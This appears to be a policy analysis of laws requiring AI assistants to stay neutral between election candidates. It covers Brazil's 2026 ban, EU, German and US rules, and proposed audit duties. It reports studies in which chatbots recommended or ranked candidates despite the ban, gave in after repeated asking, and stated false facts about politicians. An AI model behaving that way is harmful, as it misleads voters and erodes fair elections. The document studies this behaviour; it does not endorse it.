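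On November 19, Arcom went further and announced that large YouTube channels that host candidates in the 2027 presidential election must give them equitable and then equal exposure. The duty covers only channels that regularly discuss the election and carry weight in public debate, according to Loupia's *Présidentielle 2027* (2026). The next day, Arcom's president, Martin Ajdari, tried to reassure creators by promising that the rules would affect only a tiny minority of them, according to RTL's *Une très infime minorité* (2026).

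Some creators object that the rules infringe on their editorial freedom, and Bador-Fritche (2026), in *Présidentielle 2027*, asks whether Arcom can regulate platforms dominated by algorithms. A creator can interview two candidates for an hour each, but YouTube's recommendations, which the creator doesn't control, may send one interview to a million viewers and the other to ten thousand. Arcom could see from Radio France's schedule which party had the midnight slot, but a YouTube channel has no such schedule.

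## Which laws already tell AI developers to be neutral between candidates?

Brazilian election law most directly tells AI developers to be neutral between candidates. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs the country's elections, judges disputes about them and writes binding rules for each campaign. In March 2026, seven months before a general election, the court banned AI assistants from recommending candidates. The European Union, Germany and the United States have related rules, but none requires an assistant to treat rival candidates alike.

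### What Brazil bans

The court's seven justices approved the ban unanimously on March 2. The text is in TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which adds paragraph 1-C to Article 28 of the court's rules on election advertising. A company that offers an AI system may not do the following, even if the user asks:

- rank, recommend, suggest or prioritize candidates, campaigns, parties or alliances of parties
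- give opinions, indicate a preference, recommend a vote, or favor or disfavor anyone politically, directly or indirectly

Two further items ban sexual images of candidates and advertising that amounts to political violence against women.

Under this rule, Claude's advice to Mia Taylor to vote for Karen Bass would have been illegal, even though Taylor asked for it and supplied her own values. A chatbot that always named the party closest to the user's views would break the rule too. The court has therefore rejected matching the user's views, the standard that makes most sense for vote recommendations elsewhere. The ban also covers technology "equivalent" to AI, so it is unclear whether a questionnaire like StemWijzer would be legal.

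Justice Nunes Marques, who drafted the text, told the court that it was meant to keep algorithms from interfering in voters' decisions. Several civil society groups had asked for such a rule, including ARTICLE 19, which defends free expression. Its support is notable because American courts would probably treat a similar law as a restriction on speech. *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026), a technical note by ARTICLE 19 and two Brazilian research groups, argues that chatbots answer each voter privately and differently, so nobody else can spot errors or unequal treatment. It cites a 2025 survey in which 9.7% of Brazilians used chatbots as a source of information.

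The ban is too broad because every list of candidates has an order, and the resolution doesn't define when an order becomes a ranking. The table shows how narrow and broad readings of the ban would treat some invented answers.

| Answer | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Vote for Smith" | Banned | Banned |
| "Smith has the best record on crime" | Banned | Banned |
| Lists the candidates in order of their poll numbers | Allowed | Banned |
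| Describes the leading candidates and omits the minor ones | Allowed | Probably banned, as indirect disfavor |
| Lists every candidate in random order, with equal space | Allowed | Allowed |

An auditor can check the first row by reading the answer. The third and fourth rows depend on how a court interprets "prioritize" and "indirectly", and most disagreement over whether chatbots obeyed the rule comes from answers like these.

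### Compliance plans and uncertain penalties

The same resolution created Article 125-B, which requires internet companies to submit plans explaining how they will follow the court's rules. In an order of July 27, TSE (2026) set out the procedure:

1. A company with more than five million monthly users in Brazil had to submit its plan by August 16. The court can demand a simplified plan from a smaller company that has a significant effect on the election.
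2. A company that offers generative AI has to describe the safeguards that stop its systems from favoring candidates or recommending a vote, and how it keeps users from getting around them.
3. It also has to state how often it tests those safeguards, both before and during the election period.
4. The court can ask for more information or order a technical audit.
5. The company has to report its results by December 19, more than two months after the first round of voting on October 4.

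Under the order, a company's own declaration doesn't count as proof, and each measure must have an expected result that the court can assess. The public part of a company's plan must include at least one aggregate figure on results. But the detailed results of the safeguard tests, which would matter most to an outside auditor, go into a confidential part that only designated court staff can read. The final report may also leave these results out. A company can even withhold a trade secret from the court if the court's president accepts its reasons.

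A company that doesn't submit a plan gets five business days' notice. After that, the court names it on a public list, can demand the missing information directly, and bars it from the registration that companies need to sell political advertising. The registration ban doesn't affect a chatbot company that sells no political advertising.

The penalty for recommending a candidate is much less clear. Paragraph 1-C doesn't specify one. Article 28 already carried a fine of 5,000 to 30,000 reais, but it applies to the user responsible for the content and to a candidate who knowingly benefits, so it fits poorly when a company's own software wrote the answer. The July order says only that breaches of its obligations may lead to court action by parties, candidates and others whom election law entitles to sue. Rivals would then do much of the enforcing, as under the American equal opportunities rule,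 but without a political file to consult.

Nunes Marques himself told the other justices that the changes were not a package of measures to threaten and punish people in the campaign.

Boselli and colleagues welcomed paragraph 1-C and directed their criticism at the machinery around it. They made three main points in March:

- Article 125-B didn't clearly require companies to publish their plans, so the plans could become a formality.
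- It seemed to cover only companies that sell political advertising, which would have left out most chatbots.
- The rules on liability were confusing. One article makes companies jointly liable if they don't take down certain content "immediately", without saying what starts the clock.

The July order largely answered the first two criticisms by requiring a public part and tying the duty to the number of users. The third still matters for chatbots. The liability article covers synthetic content that violates the court's prohibitions, and a lawyer could argue that a vote recommendation is such content. But the article's remedy is removal, and there is nothing to take down once a voter has read a private answer.

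### What the monitors found

The only published before-and-after test is *Boca de IA* (2026), by the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio). ITS Rio put a set of election questions to seven assistants in March, before the rule took effect, and a slightly revised set of 12 questions in May. The May questions included whom to vote for, who was the best candidate for president or for governor in each of five states, and who was best on crime, health and the economy. The researchers opened a new free account on each service and started a new conversation for each question.

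| Assistant | Answers that ranked candidates, March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

ITS Rio points out that ranking rose after the court banned it. Meta AI accounts for the whole increase. It blocked election questions in March, and Meta replaced its underlying model in April. The average of the other six assistants fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. The changes for individual assistants are also unreliable, because ITS Rio collected one answer per question and the May percentages correspond to 11 answers per assistant. ChatGPT's rise from 82% to 91% is a difference of about one answer. The test found no sign that the rule reduced ranking overall, but it is too small to show that ranking increased.

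The 78% also covers very different answers, because ITS Rio took the broad reading and counted any ranking as a breach, whatever its criteria. It explained that there was no settled case law to follow. Asked who was the best candidate for president, Claude declined to choose and then summarized the polls, starting with the leader. Asked about crime, Grok offered a "practical recommendation" to consider Ronaldo Caiado, a former governor, as the candidate with the best proven record of reducing violence at state level. Both answers appear in ITS Rio's discussion of ranking, but only Grok's is close to voting advice.

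When asked who was the best candidate for governor of São Paulo, Perplexity named Tarcísio de Freitas as the strongest and cited a prediction market that gave him an 82.5% chance of winning. Brazil had banned election contracts on such markets in April. A voter who asks who would govern best may mistake a forecast of who will probably win for an answer. The assistants also rarely mentioned minor presidential candidates, such as Samara Martins and Rui Costa Pimenta, and a count of rankings doesn't measure that disadvantage.

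Other evidence from the spring shows that the favored candidate varied. In April, The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reported that ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all named "best candidates". ChatGPT chose Freitas, who had ruled out running for president, and Romeu Zema, a former governor on the right. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, a leftist seeking a fourth term, ranked between second and fifth on the chatbots' lists. His main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, a son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, ranked last or didn't appear.

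ITS Rio's fourth round, in July, covered the presidency and all 27 governor's races. The assistants ranked candidates in 90% of cases, according to Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026). That percentage isn't directly comparable with May's because the July round covered many more races.

Ekō, an international group that campaigns for corporate accountability, tested how AI assistants answer when they know a voter's politics. Between June 24 and July 1, its researchers created three voter profiles with different leanings and used each to ask ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Meta AI the same 25 questions. Diário da Região's *Alucinação eleitoral* (2026), a newspaper editorial on the study, reports that the chatbots mostly recommended a candidate who suited the profile. Grok told the conservative voter to choose Flávio Bolsonaro and the progressive voter to choose Lula. Both answers suited the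 voter's politics, but both were illegal under paragraph 1-C.

Some of the errors Ekō found would be a problem under any standard. Meta AI denied that Jair Bolsonaro had been convicted or jailed for his part in the attempted coup. It also told a user that a congressional inquiry had confirmed payments between Flávio Bolsonaro and the banker Daniel Vorcaro, although the inquiry had ended months before their relationship became public. The first error helps the Bolsonaro family and the second hurts it, so they don't establish a lean. *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos* (Lopes, 2026) reports that a test by the newspaper Correio Braziliense also found differences between platforms.

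*Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* (Panho, 2026), published on September 23, eleven days before the vote, described a study of 18,360 answers in 1,679 conversations with Claude, ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Google's AI Mode. The study found that the tools suggested candidates. Its conversations averaged about 11 answers, so they were closer to how a persistent voter behaves than ITS Rio's single questions were. Longer conversations matter because an assistant may refuse at first and comply later, a pattern that *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (The Brazilian Report, 2026) described on September 27.

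The other September report concerned InternetLab, a research center that had also asked the court for the ban. Mori (2026), in *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo*, reports that InternetLab surveyed AI tools' answers to election requests and found that the tools were reinforcing distrust of the electoral system. Distrust of voting machines can harm an election without helping any candidate, so this finding isn't by itself evidence of favoritism.

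### Why Lula came first

Two days before the vote, the Getulio Vargas Foundation (FGV), a Brazilian university and research institution, reported that 98.7% of the AI assistants' answers naming both Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro named Lula first (Caparroz, 2026, *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*). The assistants didn't recommend either man, and Caparroz cautions that the order is no sign of political preference.

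There is a good case for that caution. Alphabetical order can't explain the pattern, because Flávio comes before Luiz and Bolsonaro before Silva. But Lula was the sitting president, and he led 39% to 30% in a Genial/Quaest poll reported by Terra. An assistant that lists candidates by poll standing will name the leader first nearly every time, even if the lead is small, and would have done the same for a conservative leader.

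ITS Rio's May examples suggest that the order in which an assistant listed the candidates followed whichever measure of popularity it used, though three answers are very little evidence. Claude and ChatGPT named Lula first. Perplexity listed Flávio Bolsonaro first, citing the prediction market Polymarket, where he was ahead by about 44% to 38%.

Even so, an assistant can give a candidate an advantage without preferring him. Lula, the front-runner, was mentioned first, the best position, 98.7% of the time. He would have come first about half the time if developers had randomized the order. Whether the actual order is neutral depends on the baseline. It could also be illegal, since ITS Rio considers listing candidates by their poll numbers a form of ranking. The number of votes at stake is unknown, and the search experiments don't settle whether order alone changes minds.

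### Did the rule change anything?

The evidence doesn't show a clear change. Ranking was common before the rule and remained common in May and July. FGV's result suggests that outright recommendations were rare by October, but the September reports describe tools that still suggested candidates. The monitors asked different questions and defined a breach differently, so their results can't be compared to establish a trend. Companies had until August 16 to submit their plans, so ITS Rio's published rounds came too early to measure the plans' effect.

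ITS Rio's archive may allow a better comparison. ITS Rio also collects answers every day and lets researchers request them, but it collects them through APIs, so they may differ from what voters saw in the apps. Nascimento (2026), in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026*, argued in August that Brazil had the rule but lacked public tests of whether chatbots obeyed it. The monitors supplied some of those tests, but the court never published an official method or said what share of answers had to comply.

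No company appears to have paid a penalty before the vote, though prosecutors did take an interest. The Federal Prosecution Service has ITS Rio's May report in a case file that dates from 2025, and the electoral prosecutor's inquiry followed in September 2026, weeks before the election. The Brazilian Report wrote on September 27 that the court saw little reason to worry. The ban is so broad that strict enforcement would have put nearly every major assistant in breach, which may help explain the court's restraint.

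### The European Union: a duty to assess risk

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 regulates online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large. Under Articles 34 and 35, these services must assess the risks they create, including negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes", and take reasonable measures to reduce them. Independent auditors check their compliance every year, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

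The duty clearly applies to AI features inside designated services, such as the AI summaries in Google Search, the AI answers in Microsoft's Bing and the Grok assistant inside X. In 2024 the Commission demanded internal documents from Microsoft about the risks of Bing's generative AI, including false answers that could mislead voters. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok, mainly in response to sexualized images.

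It is less clear how the Act applies to standalone assistants. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. But the strict duties start only four months after the Commission designates a service. An assistant that answers from its training alone fits the Act's categories poorly, because lawmakers wrote them for services that host or find other people's content.

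A company can meet these duties without making its assistant neutral. If a search company finds that its AI summaries describe incumbents more fully than challengers, it has to consider whether this harms the electoral process and what measures would be reasonable, but the Act sets no baseline. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines are more specific about accuracy. They recommend that AI answers about elections draw on reliable sources, such as the electoral authorities, and that companies warn users about possible errors. These recommendations would help with a wrong polling date, but much less with an accurate answer that favors one candidate.

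Unlike the Brazilian ban, the Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from very large services, which could make audits of real answers easier.

The EU's separate AI Act classes systems as high-risk if their developers intend them to influence an election or how people vote. That definition covers a campaign's persuasion bot but doesn't obviously cover ChatGPT, whose developer says it should have no political bias.

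### Germany: neutrality toward publishers

German law bans some discrimination by media intermediaries, such as search engines and social networks, but the ban protects publishers rather than candidates. Under the Interstate Media Treaty, which the German states adopted in 2020, intermediaries with at least a million monthly users in Germany may not discriminate against journalistic offerings whose visibility they strongly influence.

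The treaty defines discrimination in two ways:

- The service systematically departs from its own published ranking criteria without an objective reason.
- The criteria themselves systematically and unfairly hinder certain offerings.

The first test is easier to apply than most neutrality standards because it checks whether a company followed its own rules, so nobody has to decide how much visibility each newspaper deserves. In 2021, Germany's media regulators found that Google had breached the ban by giving the federal health ministry's website prominent boxes that competing health publishers couldn't get.

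The ban could matter for AI search tools that favor sources from one political side. In Nick Hagar's experiment, all six models cited more left-leaning than right-leaning articles from a balanced set of search results. A conservative newspaper with similar evidence about a German search service might have a case, though it would first have to show that an AI answer counts as a selection of other people's content. Normally only the affected publisher can start a case, but regulators can act on their own when the breach is obvious.

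Candidates have no such right. If an AI search service cites every newspaper fairly but relies on one candidate's campaign website for the facts about both candidates, it hasn't discriminated against a journalistic offering. The rule can make the evidence behind an answer more balanced, but it doesn't cover how the answer treats the candidates.

### The United States: a condition of sale

President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on July 23, 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Under this principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the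 user asks for them or can readily see them.

The government has applied the order through its contracts. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to require certain items from sellers, including an acceptable use policy, a description of the model and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. A seller that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay to shut the system down.

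The order uses the word "nonpartisan" but creates no duty toward candidates. It binds agencies and, through contracts, the companies that sell to them, so it doesn't apply to the ChatGPT that a voter uses at home. It covers only judgments that developers build in on purpose, so it misses unintentional favoritism. A company can partly satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt or evaluations, without showing that its assistant treats rival candidates equally. Like most executive orders, the order states that it gives nobody a right to sue, so a candidate disfavored by an assistant's answers couldn't enforce it.

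The order could still affect voters indirectly, since companies often sell versions of the same model to the government and the public. But it would be a poor guide to neutrality between candidates because it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology to exclude, and an assistant without that ideology could still name the incumbent first. Congress would have to pass a separate law to extend the duty to public products, and that law would face the First Amendment problems that Moody and Tornillo raise.

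## Which neutrality duties could AI developers reasonably bear?

Brazil's election rule bars AI assistants from recommending candidates, ranking them or favoring one indirectly. These duties differ greatly in how easy they are to check and how much they burden voters, so lawmakers and developers would do better to consider them one at a time. The easiest duties to justify are listing names in random order and publishing tests that outsiders can repeat. The hardest is giving each candidate a fixed share of mentions. A ban on vote recommendations is a close case because it denies voters advice they asked for.

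### How far broadcasting is a guide

Broadcast law is the obvious model, and it fits in some respects. Pew estimates that more than 20 million American adults used chatbots for information about the 2026 midterms, an audience few television stations could match. Luettgau and colleagues' British survey found that many users also trust the answers.

Developers also make choices much like a station's. In July 2025, a user asked Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, what the biggest threat to Western civilization was, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix by morning. According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, the version released the next day named low fertility rates instead.

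The analogy with broadcasting fails when someone has to enforce the rules. Everyone who watches a program sees the same thing, and a rival candidate can record it. An assistant's answer goes to one person, and Metaxa and Engler point out that the AI answers in search engines disappear when the user closes the page. Because answers vary, one saved answer proves little. Restore Britain could base its complaint about *Question Time* on a single panel, but a candidate who complained about ChatGPT would need a sample of answers.

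The legal basis is missing as well, since assistants use none of the scarce frequencies on which Red Lion rested.

Another difference is that a station's editorial reaches people who may have tuned in for the weather, whereas Mia Taylor asked Claude for its advice. A rule against volunteered advice protects people who didn't ask for it, but extending that rule to requested advice overrides the voter's own choice.

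Broadcast rules that measure output over time, such as the French count of speaking time over three months, transfer best to AI assistants because an auditor can similarly measure a sample of answers. A voting advice application is a closer comparison than a television station. Its user asks a question and gets a private result, and its operator publishes the method. A German court has already ruled on what equal treatment requires of such an application.

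### The Wahl-O-Mat ruling

Wahl-O-Mat belongs to Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), a government body. Before the 2019 European Parliament election, all 41 competing parties gave their positions on its 38 statements, according to the bpb's *Stimme zu. Neutral. Stimme nicht zu* (2019). After responding to the statements, users had to choose up to eight parties, and the tool showed how well those parties matched their views.

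DW's *German court bans popular voting advice app* (2019) reported that Volt Deutschland, a small party, sued to improve Wahl-O-Mat rather than end it. On May 20, six days before the election, the Cologne Administrative Court barred the agency behind the tool from offering it until the display was changed.

The tool applied the same matching rule to every party, but users had to select parties before they saw any match scores. *Parteienrecht im Spiegel der Rechtsprechung* (Bäcker, 2020), a review of German party-law cases, explains that in practice this hurt small and little-known parties. Users could go back and select eight others, but the court held that this did not remove the disadvantage. Seeing all 41 parties would have taken six rounds.

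The same court had accepted the eight-party limit in 2011. In 2019 the agency argued that it could not change the software before the election, but the court did not find this credible. The court added that equal opportunity in elections outweighs economic considerations, even if the agency had to switch the tool off for a while. The case ended in a settlement, and the agency committed to the change. The bpb's *Auskunft nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (IFG)* (2019), a reply to a freedom of information request, explains that by "technical" limits the agency had meant conceptual and educational ones.

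Stefan Marschall, a political scientist at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf who works on the Wahl-O-Mat, disagreed with the ruling. Ddorf-Aktuell's *Düsseldorf* reports his argument that no party was preselected, that users could change their selection as often as they liked, and that the tool gives small parties a platform. Volt was probably better off with the old version than with no Wahl-O-Mat, but the alternative was a version that showed every match, and the court saw no reason to withhold the scores until users had selected parties.

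An assistant can create the same disadvantage. Suppose a voter asks who is running for mayor, and the assistant describes three candidates and offers details on any other the voter names. Voters can learn about the others this way only if they already know their names.

The ruling doesn't bind OpenAI or Google, because the German parties' right to equal opportunity applies to public bodies. Bäcker describes another 2019 case, in which a Stuttgart court ordered a publicly owned bank to open an account for a small Marxist party and rejected the argument that the party could use a private bank. A private developer would have such a duty only if a legislature created one.

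German courts also consider a program's format when deciding whether a broadcaster may exclude a party. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, they reached different verdicts on whether broadcasters could leave the new party BSW out of election programs, mainly because the programs had different concepts. In the Cologne case, the broadcaster had invited only the four strongest parties, each polling well above 10%, while BSW polled at 4% to 6%. By that reasoning, an assistant could limit itself to four names when a voter asks for the leading contenders, but not when a voter asks who is running.

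### Seven duties compared

The table rates seven possible duties. The column on US speech law concerns legal mandates, and its entries are predictions based on Tornillo and Moody. A developer that adopts a duty voluntarily raises no First Amendment problem.

| Duty | Can an auditor detect a breach? | Does it survive memory and retrieval? | What the voter loses | Would a US mandate stand? | Risk of government abuse | Can a small developer afford it? |
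|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vote recommendations | Yes if explicit, less so for hints | Partly, since persistence can overcome refusals | Advice the voter asked for | Probably not | Moderate | Yes |
| Name every qualified candidate | Yes, against the official list | Only with reliable ballot data | Brevity on long ballots | Probably not | Low | Yes, if the data are free |
| Random or rotating order | Yes, often within ten answers | Yes, if software sets the order | Almost nothing | Probably not | Low | Yes |
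| Balance over a sample | Only if the lean is fairly large | Only if tests include both | Little, if facts are exempt | Almost certainly not | High | Only with shared tests |
| Fixed shares of mentions | Yes | No, because shares depend on users' questions | Relevant answers | Almost certainly not | High | Yes, but at the cost of quality |
| Correction channel | Yes, for a specific error | Partly, since the error can return | Nothing, unless true claims disappear | Uncertain | Moderate | Yes, if complaints are few |
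| Published tests and outside audits | Yes | Yes, if tests use the real product | Nothing | Uncertain, but the best chance | Moderate | Only above a size threshold |

### Vote recommendations

Explicit recommendations are easy to spot, and the noise floor hardly matters if the rule allows none. If a regulator tolerated a small rate, an auditor who found no recommendations in 300 answers could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%.

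The test has to include persistent users. Brookings gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots, repeating a request up to five times after a refusal, and all but Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered after one or two more tries. Quiz questions are not requests for voting advice, but assistants have also answered questions about candidates when asked again after a refusal.

Refusals also depend on the wording around the question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a study of political bias in several of Switzerland's languages, found that added context made Gemini refuse less often and Grok more often. A company's assistant could therefore pass a test of short English questions and still recommend candidates to many voters.

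Hints are harder to catch than direct advice on how to vote. Liberties, a European civil liberties group, tested ChatGPT and Gemini on Hungary's 2026 election and found that they mostly avoided explicit recommendations but still guided users. ChatGPT gave match percentages for many parties, including some that weren't running, but never for Tisza, the main challenger to the governing Fidesz. In half of cases, it directed users with Tisza's views to the Democratic Coalition, a small party with little chance of entering parliament. A ban on telling people how to vote might miss this, but a rule that any service offered for one party must be offered for every party on the ballot would catch it. An auditor could check compliance by counting.

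What would voters lose under a ban? Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, offer the best estimate. They used a survey of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election and asked Gemini 3 Flash to recommend a party to each. The model saw only the person's positions on taxes and spending, immigration and climate policy, each from 1 to 11, and how important each issue was to that person, from 1 to 5. They then calculated how well a party fits a voter:

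fit = −(sum over the issues of importance × distance between the voter's and the party's positions)

Perfect agreement scores 0. A voter who is two steps from a party on immigration (importance 5), three steps away on climate (importance 2) and in full agreement on taxes scores −(10 + 6 + 0) = −16. The parties' positions came from a survey of experts.

For a slim majority of voters, Gemini chose a party that fit better than the one they had voted for. For just over 10%, its advice risked steering them to a party that fit worse. People with little education or interest in politics gained the most and are also the least likely to use a tool like Wahl-O-Mat.

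These gains are probably an upper estimate, because real users don't describe their politics in numbers and they choose parties for many reasons beyond three issues. Gemini's advice was also skewed. It recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a simple matching formula did with the same data, and it hardly ever recommended Die Linke or BSW. It agreed with the formula, which respondents could check themselves, in just under 70% of cases.

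Brazil's electoral court and the Dutch data protection authority want assistants to stop giving voting advice, and researchers at the University of Copenhagen consider chatbots unsuitable for it. The University of Amsterdam (2025) adds that many people turn to voting tools only days before an election, when they have little time to reflect on what they are told.

In *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, Erikson (2026) opposes a blanket ban on such advice. Chatbots can start from whatever a person already knows, while conventional voting tools mostly attract educated people who follow politics. Erikson would instead require companies to show how they target political advertisements, adopt policies on voting advice and submit to independent audits.

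Erikson is right about who benefits, but disclosure does little for a voter who gets bad advice. Dutch chatbots often failed to recommend a party to voters who agreed with it on every statement, and those voters would not have learned from an advertising notice which party they had missed. But a ban helps only if assistants keep refusing, and there is no clear evidence that assistants in Brazil became more restrained.

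Under a sensible policy, an assistant would not volunteer a recommendation. If a voter asked for one, it would suggest a good questionnaire covering the race. If there were none, as may happen in a city council race, the assistant could compare every candidate with the voter's stated views and show the comparison. The voter would lose little and could check the reasoning. Because developers would adopt this policy voluntarily, it would avoid the legal problem that a ban would raise in the United States by restricting political opinions that voters have asked to hear.

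### Names and their order

A duty to name every qualified candidate would apply to questions such as "Who is running for mayor?" An auditor can compare each answer with the official ballot without judging tone or choosing a baseline. If an assistant leaves out a candidate in 10% of its answers, a sample of 50 will contain at least one omission more than 99% of the time.

Retrieval is the main obstacle, because an assistant can't name candidates it hasn't found, and Erikson notes that models have less information on local candidates.

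Better data can help developers meet neutrality duties. For the midterms, OpenAI built information on registration, deadlines and voting locations into ChatGPT. It came from Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local officials. If election authorities also published certified candidate lists in a common format, even a small developer could use them.

Naming every candidate burdens voters more when the ballot is long. The 14 candidates in Makerfield fit in a few lines, but a list of the 135 people who ran for governor of California in 2003 would make the rest of the answer hard to find. On a ballot that long, an assistant could describe the leading candidates, state how it chose them and link to the complete list. This is a weaker version of the Wahl-O-Mat problem, but voters would know that other candidates exist and where to find their names.

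A duty to randomize the order of candidates' names would be even easier to bear. If two candidates are equally likely to be named first, the same name will come first in all ten answers of a ten-answer audit only about once in 500 audits. Developers can still meet this duty when the assistant uses memory or live search, as long as their software shuffles the names and gives the model the resulting order. Ohio already does something similar by rotating the order of candidates' names on its ballots.

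Voters lose almost nothing when an answer lists candidates in random order, because it can still state who leads the polls. The benefit may be small, but random ordering is worth doing because it has so little downside. It would have prevented the pattern in Brazil, where assistants nearly always named Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro.

As legal mandates in the United States, both duties would run into Moody, because they dictate whom an answer includes and in what order.

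### Balance over a sample, or fixed shares

An answer can name every candidate in random order and still praise one of them. A duty to keep answers balanced across a sample would cover tone, emphasis and sources as well, but it is much harder to enforce.

Answers in the Princeton audit had a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. With that much variation, an auditor needs about 125 independent answers to reliably detect an average lean of 0.2 points, and about 500 to detect 0.1. To detect a 0.2-point difference between the answers that Democrats and Republicans receive, the auditor needs about 250 from each group. An auditor can easily collect that many through an API, but would struggle to do so for many races using real accounts with memory on. A legal duty would therefore work only against a fairly large lean.

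The law would also have to define balance, and whoever defines it can build in an advantage. A formula like France's, which reserves a third of politicians' speaking time for the president and government, would favor incumbents.

President Trump's order on "woke AI" shows another danger. It demands neutrality but, as Brookings points out, counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological. An agency that could judge an assistant's tone could also punish accurate answers that embarrass the president. Erikson raises a related risk, that the US government could influence other countries' elections through orders to American companies.

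Sample balance is easier to defend as a standard that a developer sets for itself. The company can state in advance what it counts as balanced, run the test and publish the answers, and critics can dispute its definition.

Requiring a fixed share of mentions for each candidate avoids arguments about tone, but an assistant cannot choose its questions the way a broadcaster chooses what to air. If 80% of the questions about a race concern Smith, who is in the news, an assistant that answers every question equally well will mention Smith far more often than the other candidate, Jones. To reach an even split, it would have to bring up Jones with people who asked about Smith, or refuse some of their questions. A regulator could limit the quota to general questions about the race, but there the duty to name every candidate achieves much of the same result without dictating how long each description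 should be.

### A correction channel for candidates

Candidates have a strong motive to find errors about themselves, and they can ask an assistant about their race as easily as any voter. They would have plenty to report, since factual errors were common in the election answers that Forum AI tested. A workable procedure would have four steps:

1. The candidate submits the false statement, the question that produced it and evidence that it is false.
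2. The developer checks the claim by a deadline, which gets shorter as the election approaches.
3. If the statement is false, the developer blocks it or adds the correct information to what the model reads.
4. The developer publishes the complaint and its decision, so that rivals can object.

An auditor can check whether a correction worked by asking the same question many times. If the error appeared in 30% of answers before the correction and in none of 50 afterward, the true rate is probably now below 6%. The auditor should repeat the test later, because the assistant may find the same false page again.

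The channel could also favor candidates with more legal resources. An incumbent might dispute every unflattering sentence, and a nervous developer might find it easier to delete a true statement than to defend it. The channel should therefore cover only checkable facts, and the developer should have to give reasons for removing a statement as well as for keeping it.

The former US personal attack rule required stations to offer airtime for a reply, but an AI assistant has no shared audience to hear one. Notifying everyone who saw an error would require the developer to search private conversations. It is more realistic to expect developers to correct future answers.

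A US law that required developers to carry a candidate's own wording would resemble the right of reply that the Supreme Court struck down in Tornillo. A law that only required them to accept complaints and respond would have a better chance of being upheld. The cost of handling complaints depends on how many there are, and an assistant with few users would probably receive few.

### Published tests and outside audits

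Published tests let outsiders check whether a company keeps its other promises, though they don't make an assistant neutral. Peters and colleagues point out that EU law requires assessments of AI systems that influence elections, but that no standardized audit exists. Brookings knows of no shared benchmark for political bias and criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for revealing too little about their own tests. That criticism applies more to OpenAI, since Metaxa and Engler describe Anthropic's evaluation as open source.

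A useful test would compare rival candidates in the same race, which neither company's published tests do. It would run on the consumer product with memory and search switched on. The company would publish the questions and the raw answers.

Outsiders also need to be able to run their own tests. Metaxa and Engler don't expect companies to provide dependable access voluntarily, because social media companies kept changing their rules on data. A legal right of access would be more reliable, but it should cover only controlled questions sent through test accounts. Most audits don't need real conversations, and a regulator that could demand them would learn what individual citizens had asked about the government's opponents.

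Erikson prefers that a politically independent agency do the auditing but notes that some countries, including Canada, lack a suitable one. Until they create one, governments or companies could fund universities and civil society groups to do it, or companies could hire their own auditors, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires. Publishing the raw answers matters even more when companies hire their own auditors, because an auditor has a reason to be lenient with the company paying it.

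The burden should depend on a developer's size. A user threshold like the one for Brazil's compliance plans would spare most small developers. A developer that builds on a larger company's model could rely partly on that company's tests, but would still have to test its own instructions and search tool.

American courts are more likely to accept a disclosure duty than the others, because they often allow laws that require companies to disclose plain facts about their products. Such a law could still be struck down. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because the reports would have compelled them to express views on controversial subjects. A law that required raw test results would therefore be easier to defend in court than one that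 made a company rate its own political bias.

### Can competition do the job?

Neutrality duties may be unnecessary if voters can choose among many assistants. TechFreedom argues against equal time because audiences now have plenty of alternatives to broadcasting, and the same argument applies to chatbots. The market already offers chatbots with different political leanings. The chatbots Brookings tested included two from conservative social media companies, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search. Asked to rate the parties from 0 to 100, nearly every chatbot gave both 50 or declined, but Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70.

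These products offer a choice but don't make any single answer more balanced. Arya gave inconsistent answers to 42.5% of the 80 quiz questions. Truth Search scored left of center even though it cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative. Brookings argues that building rival partisan assistants will further polarize the information people receive.

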